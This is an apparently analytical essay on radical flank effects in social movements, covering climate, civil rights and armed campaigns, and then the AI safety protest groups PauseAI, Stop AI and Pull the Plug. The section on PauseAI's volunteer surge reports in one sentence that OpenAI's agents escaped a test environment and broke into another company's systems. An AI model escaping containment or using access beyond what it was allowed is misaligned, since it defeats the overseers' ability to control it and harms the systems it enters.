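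McKibben may have made this argument famous, but Carbon Tracker, a financial research group in London, had already expressed it in financial terms. He took an important figure in his article from the group's 2011 report, *Unburnable Carbon*.

For contrast, Schifeling and Hoffman looked at Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change and had much less effect on the debate. They suggest that her message was too far from mainstream views for anyone to translate it into business terms. That may be right, but a single book is hard to compare with a campaign that had organisers on many campuses. The book also came out late in the period they studied, just before coverage slumped.

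Blondeel (2019) concludes that the divestment movement only partly succeeded in making fossil fuels seem illegitimate. Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,474 news articles about divestment, published over ten years, to see how the press connected students and university leaders with moral and financial reasons for divesting. They cover a longer period than Blondeel but don't test whether divestment made milder policies more acceptable. Most recent experiments on climate activism have varied the protesters' tactics, not their demands.

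### Supporting a group and accepting a policy

Simpson and colleagues found that a radical agenda barely changed support for the moderates, but this need not contradict the case for radical demands, because they asked people about an organisation, while Simonovits asked about policies. Someone in the river town could decide that a discharge limit is reasonable without wanting to join Friends of the River. She could also donate to Friends of the River because she dislikes Shut It Down, without having an opinion on discharge limits.

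The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments also proposed little that an extreme demand could make seem acceptable. The climate group aimed to educate the public and develop "best practices", and the animal group aimed to raise awareness of cruelty. Neither description centred on a specific policy, such as a carbon tax, that could have looked milder beside a call to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Simpson and colleagues did ask about climate policies separately, but by then they had set aside the comparison of agendas and reported only the effect of radical tactics.

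Both findings can therefore be true. A radical demand might make a milder law easier to pass without increasing the membership or income of the moderate group that proposed the law. An experiment could test this by giving a moderate group a specific proposal, varying only the radicals' demand, and measuring support for the proposal and the group separately.

### The first-step objection

An extreme demand can also make a modest rule harder to accept. If everyone is arguing about whether to close the plant, people may stop judging the discharge limit on its merits and ask whether it will lead to closure. A person who would be happy with the limit has reason to oppose it when:

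benefit of the rule < rise in the chance of the extreme outcome × loss from that outcome

Suppose a café owner thinks a cleaner river would be worth £1,000 to him, but he would lose £20,000 if the plant closed, because its workers are his customers. If he thinks the limit makes closure 2 percentage points more likely, his expected loss is £400 and he supports the limit. If Shut It Down's campaign convinces him that the figure is 10 points, his expected loss is £2,000 and he opposes it. The limit itself has not changed, and he may agree that it looks moderate compared with closure.

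Radicals sometimes give people good reason to think this way. McElwee said that once abolishing ICE became a mainstream position among Democrats, he would also demand reparations for detainees and the decriminalisation of migration, and that when those became centrist he would "think of something even more left wing". Opponents who believed him would have little reason to compromise in the hope of ending the argument.

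The objection is strongest when the modest rule creates the powers that the extreme one would need. A law that lets a regulator refuse permission to train an AI system is a more plausible first step towards a halt than a law that requires companies to publish their safety tests.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* argues that demands such as Medicare for All (government health insurance for everyone) and closed borders have paralysed American politics instead of bringing moderate reform closer. It notes that Congress is passing fewer laws than ever, but party polarisation alone could explain that. Support for the moderate policies rose in Simonovits's experiments, which is evidence against the objection. But the experiments are a weak test of it, because people worry about first steps mainly when they think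 somebody has the power to take the next one.

Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* objects to the tactic for another reason. It accepts that people should argue for unpopular policies they believe in, but opposes backing unsound ones to make something else look reasonable. Few people think their own arguments are bad, so a donor who funds extreme ideas for tactical reasons has no good way to tell which ones deserve the money.

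The New Republic doubts that there is still a single range of acceptable opinion to shift. Republicans and Democrats each have a range of policies they find acceptable, and the two may hardly overlap. Schifeling and Hoffman are more hopeful, and think changing the terms of a polarised debate may work better than confronting opponents directly. But a demand that makes a carbon tax sound ordinary to Democrats could convince Republicans that the tax is the first step towards abolishing the oil industry. Average public support could then stay the same, even though the tax had become easier to pass in one state and harder in another.

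## What makes the effect positive or negative

Radical demands, blockades and riots can each help moderates with one audience and hurt them with another. Researchers have proposed several conditions that might determine whether the effect is positive or negative. The most systematic account is Devashree Gupta's model of bargaining between a movement and its target, the government or company it wants to influence.

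### Gupta's bargaining game

Gupta classifies the possible outcomes by which part of the movement gains.

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals gain | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement becomes more radical: a negative radical flank effect |
| Radicals lose | The target makes mild concessions: a positive radical flank effect | The whole movement grows weaker |

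Her labels are narrower than Haines's. He would also call the effect positive if the radicals helped the moderates and gained something themselves.

In the game, the moderates first choose whether to set themselves apart from the radicals, for example by condemning them or by working only through official channels. The target then decides whether to concede. If the moderates have set themselves apart, the target can reward them alone, but otherwise any concession goes to the whole movement. If the target refuses and is strong, it represses both groups. If it refuses and is weak, it eventually loses, and the moderates share in the victory only if they stayed with the radicals.

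Suppose the council in the invented river town faces these costs:

- £200,000 to give Friends of the River its discharge limit;
- £600,000 to satisfy Shut It Down as well, by closing the plant gradually;
- £100,000 to refuse and successfully end the blockade;
- £1 million to refuse and fail, so that the plant closes at once.

Gupta's target is either strong or weak, but a real council would have to guess. If p is its chance of ending the blockade, then:

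expected cost of refusing = £100,000 × p + £1,000,000 × (1 − p)

| Chance of ending the blockade | Expected cost of refusing | If the moderates stand apart | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £730,000 | Council grants the limit | Council satisfies both groups |
| 70% | £370,000 | Council grants the limit | Council refuses |
| 95% | £145,000 | Council refuses | Council refuses |

If the moderates, Friends of the River, have separated themselves from Shut It Down, the council's best move is to concede to them alone whenever p is below about 89 percent. But separating turns a refusal into a deal only when p is between 44 and 89 percent. Below 44 percent, the council would have conceded anyway, and Friends of the River might have got more by staying with Shut It Down.

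The example assumes that a deal ends the blockade. At p = 70 percent, if the blockade had a 60 percent chance of continuing after the deal, the deal's expected cost would be £200,000 + 0.6 × £370,000 = £422,000, and the council should refuse it.

Rooney lists five variables in Gupta's account. The movement must be divided, and outsiders must notice the division. The direction of the effect then depends on how clearly the moderates set themselves apart, how vulnerable the target is and how much it would lose by giving in, including any supporters. The cage-free egg campaigns fit the last variable, since companies agreed to a change they could afford. Gupta tried her model on only three cases, which did not include the civil rights movement.

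### Telling the groups apart

A positive effect should be more likely when differentiation is high, meaning that outsiders can clearly tell the moderates from the radicals. The Texas women's movement in *Are You One of Those Women?* fits this prediction.

The Philippines fits the same pattern. When mass protests forced out the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, communist guerrillas had been fighting in the countryside since 1969. Chenoweth and Schock think the guerrillas probably made the unarmed opposition more acceptable to the Filipino elite and to American officials, who feared a communist revolution. The Catholic Church supported the protesters but remained critical of the guerrillas.

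In 1988, Burma's protesters were just as separate from the country's armed rebels, but this helped them little. The rebels fought in remote areas and the protesters marched in the cities, but the military government crushed the marches, claiming that, like the rebels, the protesters threatened national security. Unlike the United States in the Philippines, the governments closest to Burma's rulers were unwilling to switch sides.

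South Africa is harder to reconcile with the prediction. In 1952 the African National Congress (ANC) and its allies began a campaign of openly breaking apartheid laws, and ANC membership rose from about 7,000 to 100,000. Riots broke out that October. The organisers condemned them, but the government still used them to justify harsher laws, and the organisers called off the campaign the following April. In the 1980s the unarmed movement borrowed the ANC's rhetoric and treated its armed wing as part of the same struggle, and still succeeded. The lawful wing of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty had real connections to a covert one, but the South African government punished peaceful protesters in 1952 without needing any such connection.

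### Violence against people

Most researchers expect violence against people to hurt moderates. Chenoweth and Schock carried out one of the broadest tests of this, studying 106 largely nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or form a new country.

| Armed flank | Campaigns | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
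| From within the campaign | 29 | 41% |
| Separate group in the same country | 19 | 53% |

Campaigns with an armed flank did about 14 points worse than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chenoweth and Schock also found no general direct effect after allowing for other differences. The margin of error around the 14-point gap runs from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of about 4, so the data are compatible with a large harm but not with a large benefit. Flanks from within the campaign look worse than separate armed groups, as one would expect if differentiation helps, but with so few campaigns this difference could easily be due to chance.

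Armed flanks may do harm by reducing turnout. Chenoweth and Schock estimate that campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one in countries of similar size. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. Once the researchers controlled for turnout, which they could do for only 80 campaigns, the estimated reduction in the chance of success from having an armed flank shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3. This fits the idea that violence frightens people away. But the researchers can't rule out that small campaigns are more likely to develop armed flanks to make up for their lack of numbers.

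*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (Tompkins, 2015) found that states were more likely to repress movements with a radical flank, and repressed them more severely. Fewer people took part after the repression, but the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress. Perhaps some governments also made more concessions, which offset the harm.

Clearer evidence about public opinion comes from Barcelona. In May 2016, a squatters' group with links to 15-M, Spain's anti-austerity movement, started a riot while researchers were conducting a face-to-face survey. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, used the timing to estimate the riot's effect. Peace Science Digest's *Movement Violence Can Lead to a Decline in Public Support* reports that support for 15-M fell by 12 points overall. Support fell least among core supporters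 and more among weak supporters, opponents and people with no allegiance, which is a serious problem for a movement trying to broaden its support.

The survey measured support for the movement as a whole, so it doesn't show how support for 15-M's peaceful groups changed. In the experiments by Simpson et al. and Dasch et al., moderate groups lost no support when a violent group was also present, and sometimes gained some. Violence may therefore make a movement less popular while making its peaceful groups look better by comparison.

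The amount and target of the violence probably matter too. The ANC's armed wing mainly attacked physical facilities in the 1980s, and Chenoweth and Schock think this restraint helped the movement keep its foreign support. They also cite Rohlinger's finding that moderate organisations in the American anti-abortion movement could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves when those groups used violence.

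### The case for force

The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that those willing to use force and violence tended to be more successful than those that were not.

Gamson's finding that groups using force succeeded more often does not show that they helped the moderates beside them. According to Chenoweth and Schock, he also found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same interests. Even the link between force and success may not be causal, because groups may be more willing to use force when they are already winning. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and suggested that political circumstances mattered more than the groups' characteristics.

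Frances Fox Piven, another scholar of protest, argues that activists under-report violence to protect their image, and that sympathetic scholars also under-report it. If historical accounts make successful movements seem more peaceful than they were, they will also understate how effective violence was.

A few such errors could change Chenoweth and Schock's comparison. Suppose 8 of the 35 successful campaigns they recorded as having no armed flank actually had one, and they made no such errors among the failures. Then campaigns with and without an armed flank would both have succeeded about 54 percent of the time. But they counted a flank from within a campaign only if it had killed at least one opponent, and they found separate armed groups in lists of wars and insurgencies. Violence on that scale is hard to hide. Piven's objection is more persuasive for riots and beatings, which often fall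 below their threshold.

### Timing and momentum

Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in a 2004 conference paper that radicals are more likely to help moderates at the height of protest, before the authorities have made concessions. Once the movement declines, radicals may damage the moderates' image.

The civil rights movement partly fits this rule. The Birmingham campaign came before the major laws of 1964 and 1965, and most of the riots that Wasow linked to Republican gains came after them. But the moderates' income kept growing in the late 1960s, which does not fit. The South African riots of 1952 do not fit either, because they broke out at the height of the campaign and harmed it badly. Moderates would also find the rule hard to apply, because they may not know that a movement has peaked until long afterwards.

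Existing momentum toward a policy should also help, because a government that expects to give way eventually may prefer to do so on the moderates' terms. Britain's ban on new oil and gas licences fits this, since the Labour Party already supported the policy while Just Stop Oil was blocking roads. Birmingham fits less well, because a serious civil rights law had seemed unattainable only a few years earlier.

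Momentum also makes it easy to credit radicals with changes that would have happened anyway. To show that momentum matters, researchers would need to find that radicals add more to a cause that is already advancing than to one that is stuck.

### Polarisation

In a polarised society, people who already oppose a movement may be quicker to treat its radicals as typical, so the effect on moderates should be worse. *Interpreting Unrest* used surveys taken in four American cities before and after the 1967 riots. It found that the violence widened the gap between Black and white opinion on whether the rioters had legitimate grievances and whether the unrest would help Black Americans. The surveys didn't measure support for moderate organisations, but a wider gap would make it harder for one organisation to appeal to both groups.

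In a study of reader comments in Germany, Mayrhofer and colleagues found a short-term gain for moderates in the left-leaning outlet and a loss in the right-leaning one. By contrast, party made no difference in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, though that experiment included no politician or commentator who treated moderates and radicals as one group.

### The size, fame and organisation of the moderates

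News about radicals should do less to help or harm the reputation of a famous organisation than that of an unknown one, because people already have settled opinions of the famous one. The moderate groups Simpson and colleagues invented gained more support than Friends of the Earth did during the M25 blockades, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive. Nobody seems to have varied the fame of the moderates in an experiment.

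Size could also matter because a small moderate organisation may lose its place to the radicals. In Sri Lanka, several Tamil parties formed a united front in 1972 to seek autonomy by peaceful means, but it never won firm loyalty from its supporters. By the late 1970s the militants, including the Tamil Tigers, were no longer a fringe. The Tigers became the leading Tamil organisation and fought a civil war that ended in their defeat in 2009. Size alone is not enough protection, since the ANC had about 100,000 members when the 1952 campaign collapsed.

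Moderates who can control their supporters should have more to offer a government. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019) tested this in *Better the Devil You Know?*, using data on nonviolent campaigns from 1946 to 2006. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 percent of the years in which armed groups with similar goals carried out at least three terrorist attacks, and in 36 percent of other years. In the study's statistical model, terrorism was associated with gains only when the nonviolent campaign had a clear hierarchy and central leadership.

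Belgioioso and colleagues cite Albania as an example. In late 1990, the communist leader Ramiz Alia met the new Democratic Party and promised multi-party elections. Attackers had lynched police officers and damaged public buildings, and the party had denounced the violence. But communist governments had been falling across eastern Europe, so Alia already had a strong reason to concede.

The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. If a centrally led campaign had a 30 percent chance of substantial gains in a year without terrorism, its estimated chance in a similar year with terrorism would be about 90 percent. Belgioioso and colleagues found no such pattern for riots or for violent flanks in general. They also warn that encouraging violence would normally hurt moderates more than it helped them, partly because it reduces participation and can let the violent group take over.

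### The strength of the target

Gupta's model predicts that a confident government will repress the whole movement, while a vulnerable one is more likely to bargain with the moderates. The Philippines fits the second case, because corruption had weakened Marcos's army and parts of the American government were withdrawing support from him. But if a target is weak enough for the radicals to win outright, moderates who broke with them could be left out of the victory.

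Chenoweth and Schock found no sign that a state's capacity or level of democracy changed the effect of an armed flank. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because they measured capacity with an index of national capabilities, which would not reflect a sudden split in the army or the loss of a foreign ally.

Officials' discretion may matter more than the state's strength. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. They found that the radical flank effect harmed businesses when regulators had wide discretion but helped them when regulators had little. They argue that discretion affects how much regulators' accountability to the public matters. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* calls this the first research on the effect in regulated markets, so it is too early to assume that other industries work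 the same way.

### How strong the evidence is

| Condition | Expected direction for moderates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can tell the groups apart | Positive | Moderate: Texas and the Philippines fit, but Burma and South Africa do not |
| Radicals use violence against people | Negative for turnout and the movement's popularity; unclear for support for moderate groups | Moderate for popularity, weaker for turnout |
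| Radicals act at the height of protest, before concessions | Positive | Weak: the cases conflict |
| The cause already has momentum | Positive | **Theory alone**: examples can't separate the radicals' effect from the existing trend |
| The public is polarised | Negative among opponents, possibly positive among sympathisers | Weak to moderate: the German comments fit, but an American experiment does not |
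| The moderates are famous | Smaller effect in either direction | **Theory alone**: no direct test |
| The moderates have a central leadership | Positive | Weak: one statistical study of terrorism, with an implausibly large estimate |
| The target is weak | Positive, unless the radicals can win outright | Weak: some cases fit, but the cross-country data do not |
| The concession is cheap for the target | Positive | Weak: the corporate campaigns fit, but nobody has isolated the effect of cost |
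| Regulators have wide discretion | Positive if the moderates also oppose the business | Weak: one study of one industry |

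## PauseAI, Stop AI and the other AI protest groups

AI safety activist groups range from organisations that lobby politely to one that chains office doors shut. Most began in 2023 or later, so researchers have had little time to study whether the radical groups help or harm the moderate ones.

### Goals and tactics in late 2026

Policy institutes such as GovAI have the mildest goals and tactics. They want rules and testing for frontier AI, and seek them through research and advice.

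ControlAI wants governments to prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities, which is a much more radical goal, but its tactics are just as conventional. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most professionalised of the activist groups. It doesn't organise demonstrations, but it once hired a blimp to fly over an AI safety summit, and it has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction.

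Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, two months after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who used to work on animal welfare. It vets its volunteers, and in April 2026 it combined a demonstration on Capitol Hill with meetings with members of Congress.

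Pull the Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, combines a mild demand with disruptive tactics, much as Insulate Britain did. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. Pull the Plug's *About Us* calls the group non-violent and not "anti-AI". Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report, describes four of the group's activists disrupting a London dinner at which an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Some of the group's members came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion.

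Stop AI is radical in both its goals and its tactics. It wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, and it breaks the law openly to draw attention to that demand.

| Group | Main demand | Position on lawbreaking | Size | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy institutes | Rules and testing | Work within the law | Professional staff | Research and advice |
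| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Works within the law | Professional staff | Lobbying and advertising |
| PauseAI | Temporary pause on training the most powerful systems | Forbids it | Groups in 17 countries | Marches and small protests |
| PauseAI US | Pause | Forbids it | Unknown | Lobbying and demonstrations |
| Stop the AI Race | An end to the race between AI companies | Unclear | Unknown | Marches |
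| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | Accepts non-violent direct action | About 300 members | Interrupting industry events |
| Stop AI | Permanent international ban | Accepts non-violent lawbreaking | About 20 people at a June 2026 event | Blockades |

Even the larger protests are small. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimates that a joint march by PauseAI and Pull the Plug in London in February 2026 had 300 people at its peak. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. In November, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds at another PauseAI march.

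### How Stop AI broke away

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal direct action. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men started Stop AI in 2024.

PauseAI's rule kept its name off the blockades that followed, but it also left the people most willing to break the law in a group that PauseAI could not control. Stop AI soon began to target others in the movement. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. In April another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher who warns about AI's dangers. Anyone in those audiences could tell Stop AI from the moderates, but few members of the public were there.

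### The blockade and the trial

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused to move.

Stop AI wanted a trial, as the opponents of GM crops had. In November 2025 someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at an event to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena. The group said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people heard about the threat of extinction.

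In 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of four misdemeanours, rejecting her defence that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist at Berkeley, had testified for her. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one of the charges on free speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. English juries had often accepted a similar defence from people who destroyed GM crops, but the English public already disliked GM food, whereas a San Francisco jury may not have felt that way about OpenAI.

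Some researchers supported Kaufmyn openly. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger as saying she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Krueger runs Evitable, a non-profit that informs the public about AI risks. His praise may help Stop AI, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to separate Evitable from the blockade.

### Kirchner's disappearance

By autumn 2025 Stop AI was also arguing about its message. The group had said on its banners that AI would kill everyone, but its new leader, Matthew Hall, thought that people who become too frightened "just kind of shut down". The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) writes that the change apparently frustrated Kirchner.

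In November, Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Goldman identifies the member as Kirchner and the colleague as Hall. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, so he has not answered any of these allegations.

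Stop AI reacted much as moderates do when radicals embarrass them. It denounced the member's actions and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. It later said it had removed both founders in 2025 and its current leaders were deeply committed to non-violence. PauseAI US distanced itself from the whole group, saying it had not worked with Stop AI since its founding. But Transformer notes that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

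Outsiders might find it hard to tell who belongs to Stop AI. The group announced in April 2026 that Reichstadter was no longer a member, but that November he addressed one of its protests and described himself as a co-founder.

### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and consumed only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a similar hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) covered the London strike for the culture magazine *Dazed*. Neither company responded to the protests.

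A hunger strike is drastic but legal, so it falls between PauseAI's marches and Stop AI's blockades. It is also hard to attribute to a group. Farahn Morgan reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025, before he began his strike, but Gazetteer SF later attributed the strike to a Stop AI member.

Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He was on his tenth day by 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). Callender wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) adds that he wants Anthropic to stop training AI and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. But *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters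 third day* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would end the strike if Anthropic met any one of them. His other requests include a direct warning to users, which is much milder than a halt. News reports have not generally linked him to any of the protest groups.

### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

If people can't distinguish Stop AI from PauseAI, they are more likely to blame PauseAI for Stop AI's actions, and PauseAI has less to gain from the contrast between them. The protests of 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, provide a small test of this. In the morning, former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers joined a lawful rally against RSI. At noon, Stop AI members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance, and police arrested four of them.

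Three news reports described the day differently:

- KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two rallies and says that a second group, Stop AI, carried out the blockade.
- IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* names Stop AI but says that the demonstrations "escalated later in the day", as if the blockade were a later stage of one protest.
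- Africanews' *US* (2026) mentions neither the arrests nor any group by name.

Only the first article makes the division clear. Three articles are too few to show how the press usually covers these groups, and nobody seems to have counted articles about them as Berglund and colleagues did for Just Stop Oil.

Some articles cover PauseAI and Stop AI together. Goldman profiled both in April 2026, after a man attacked Altman's home. Both groups said he had never been a member of either. Goldman noted that the groups have similar names, and Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told her that people easily conflate such movements. Even a specialist newsletter can blur the differences. Transformer updated its guide to clarify that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI, and PauseAI supporters had objected to the label "anti-AI". The public is even less likely to know that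 PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations.

The groups also appear at each other's events. PauseAI won't break the law, but it organised its February march with Pull the Plug, which advocates direct action. Stop AI took part in a Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco the following month. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists Pull the Plug and PauseAI one after the other for readers looking for a group to join. The groups need to cooperate if they want large crowds, but cooperation makes them harder to tell apart.

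### Whether anyone has heard of them

Public opinion of PauseAI can't rise or fall much if few people know it exists. Just Stop Oil was already well known before its M25 protests. No one seems to have polled how many people have heard of the AI groups, but marches of a few hundred people are unlikely to have made them widely known. An effect is more plausible among people whose work involves AI policy, such as ministers' advisers, donors and technology reporters. They know the moderate groups and may treat them differently because of the radicals.

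Funding would be one place to look for a radical flank effect. Gates (2026) argues in a November appeal, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, that grassroots groups have been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. That would fit Haines's prediction that donors prefer the institutes as a safer option, but donors might have preferred research to protest even if Stop AI had never existed.

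### The missing experiment

No published survey or experiment appears to measure whether radical AI protesters help or harm moderate AI safety groups. The closest research is on other topics, such as which issues make the public see AI as a threat. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons the most likely to do so. This may help campaigners choose a message, but it isn't evidence about flank effects.

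A basic experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a Stop AI blockade, a PauseAI march or neither, then ask everyone about a policy institute and its proposal for compulsory safety tests. They would need about 2,400 people in total to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. They should also ask whether people see safety tests as a first step towards a ban.

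A second experiment could test whether it matters that people can tell the groups apart. Half the participants would read a report like KTVU's, with two distinct groups, and half would read about the same events as a single protest that escalated. If the moderates did worse in the second version, they would have good reason to put effort into explaining how they differ from the radicals.

### PauseAI's surge in volunteers

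PauseAI grew very quickly in August and September 2026, but it is hard to say how much of that growth, if any, radicals caused. Formosa Deportiva gives figures for weekly volunteer sign-ups.

| Period | New volunteers per week |
|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face incident | About 50 (implied) |
| After it | About 100 |
| Week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post | 681 |

In the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's systems. On 9 September, Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in a post that he was resigning because AI could cause human extinction. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that the post had more than 170 million views.

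A case for crediting the radicals could start with Kaufmyn, who went to jail on 14 August, between the two events. In September, a Pull the Plug activist climbed on a chair at a London conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Either the jailing or the speech could have led people to look for an AI protest group and choose PauseAI as the respectable one, as housewives once chose NOW.

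But nobody knows how many people would have signed up without the radicals. If 660 would have joined PauseAI in Coxon's week anyway, the radicals brought in 21 volunteers. If 720 would have joined, the radicals deterred 39.

The timing suggests that the news about AI was the main cause of the jump in sign-ups. Stop AI had been blocking doors since at least early 2025, yet PauseAI was still attracting only about 50 volunteers a week in the summer of 2026. Sign-ups then jumped in the same week as Coxon's post. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

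Groups with little connection to Stop AI grew too. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that campaigns on data centres, grew from 400 to 4,000. The comparison is rough, because many of the charity's supporters probably care more about the countryside than about extinction, but it suggests that interest in AI was rising regardless of the blockades.

The sign-ups can't all be attributed to Coxon's post either. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin the same week, and that the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The protests may have recruited people directly, but Coxon's post may also have made them larger. Daily sign-up figures for each city would help separate these causes, as would asking new volunteers where they first heard of PauseAI.

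Even a clear answer would cover only recruitment, not what the rest of the public thinks of PauseAI.

### Two possible flank effects

PauseAI has presented itself as a moderate group from early on. In a 2024 Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, Elmore called its methods "very moderate" and said she wanted to be "the moderate base" for other organisations. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, thinks activists who glue themselves to roads would turn the public against the movement and give AI companies an excuse to call them criminals.

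PauseAI looks moderate beside Stop AI, but an official who is considering safety tests may well see it as the radical flank, because it wants companies to stop training their best systems.

The demand for a pause may also be becoming less radical. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed National Nurses United and Public Citizen as partners in an October 2026 protest, alongside Stop the AI Race. If large unions and consumer groups continue to call for a freeze, calling for a pause will no longer distinguish radical groups from the rest.

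Researchers could therefore measure two possible effects. PauseAI's radical demand, which it pursues lawfully, could affect the policy institutes, though Simpson and colleagues found that such demands helped moderates little or not at all. Stop AI's tactics could affect PauseAI, and the same experiments found that radical tactics helped moderates slightly. But the participants read separate descriptions of two groups with different names, while people who see news of an AI protest may not realise that there is more than one group.

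## Calls for a global halt to AI development

The best-known advocates of a halt to AI development have relied on open letters, a magazine article, a book and a draft treaty. Protest groups make many of the same demands, but these documents don't involve disruptive tactics, so they offer a chance to see whether an extreme demand alone can make milder ones acceptable. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to say that AI should advance more slowly, and supporters of a halt could claim some of the credit.

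### What the campaigners want to stop

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, but no major company stopped.

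Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *TIME* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

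Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. They suggest a treaty banning research into more powerful methods and making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

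A month later the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter and vaguer statement, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems.

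| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Voluntary, then a government moratorium |
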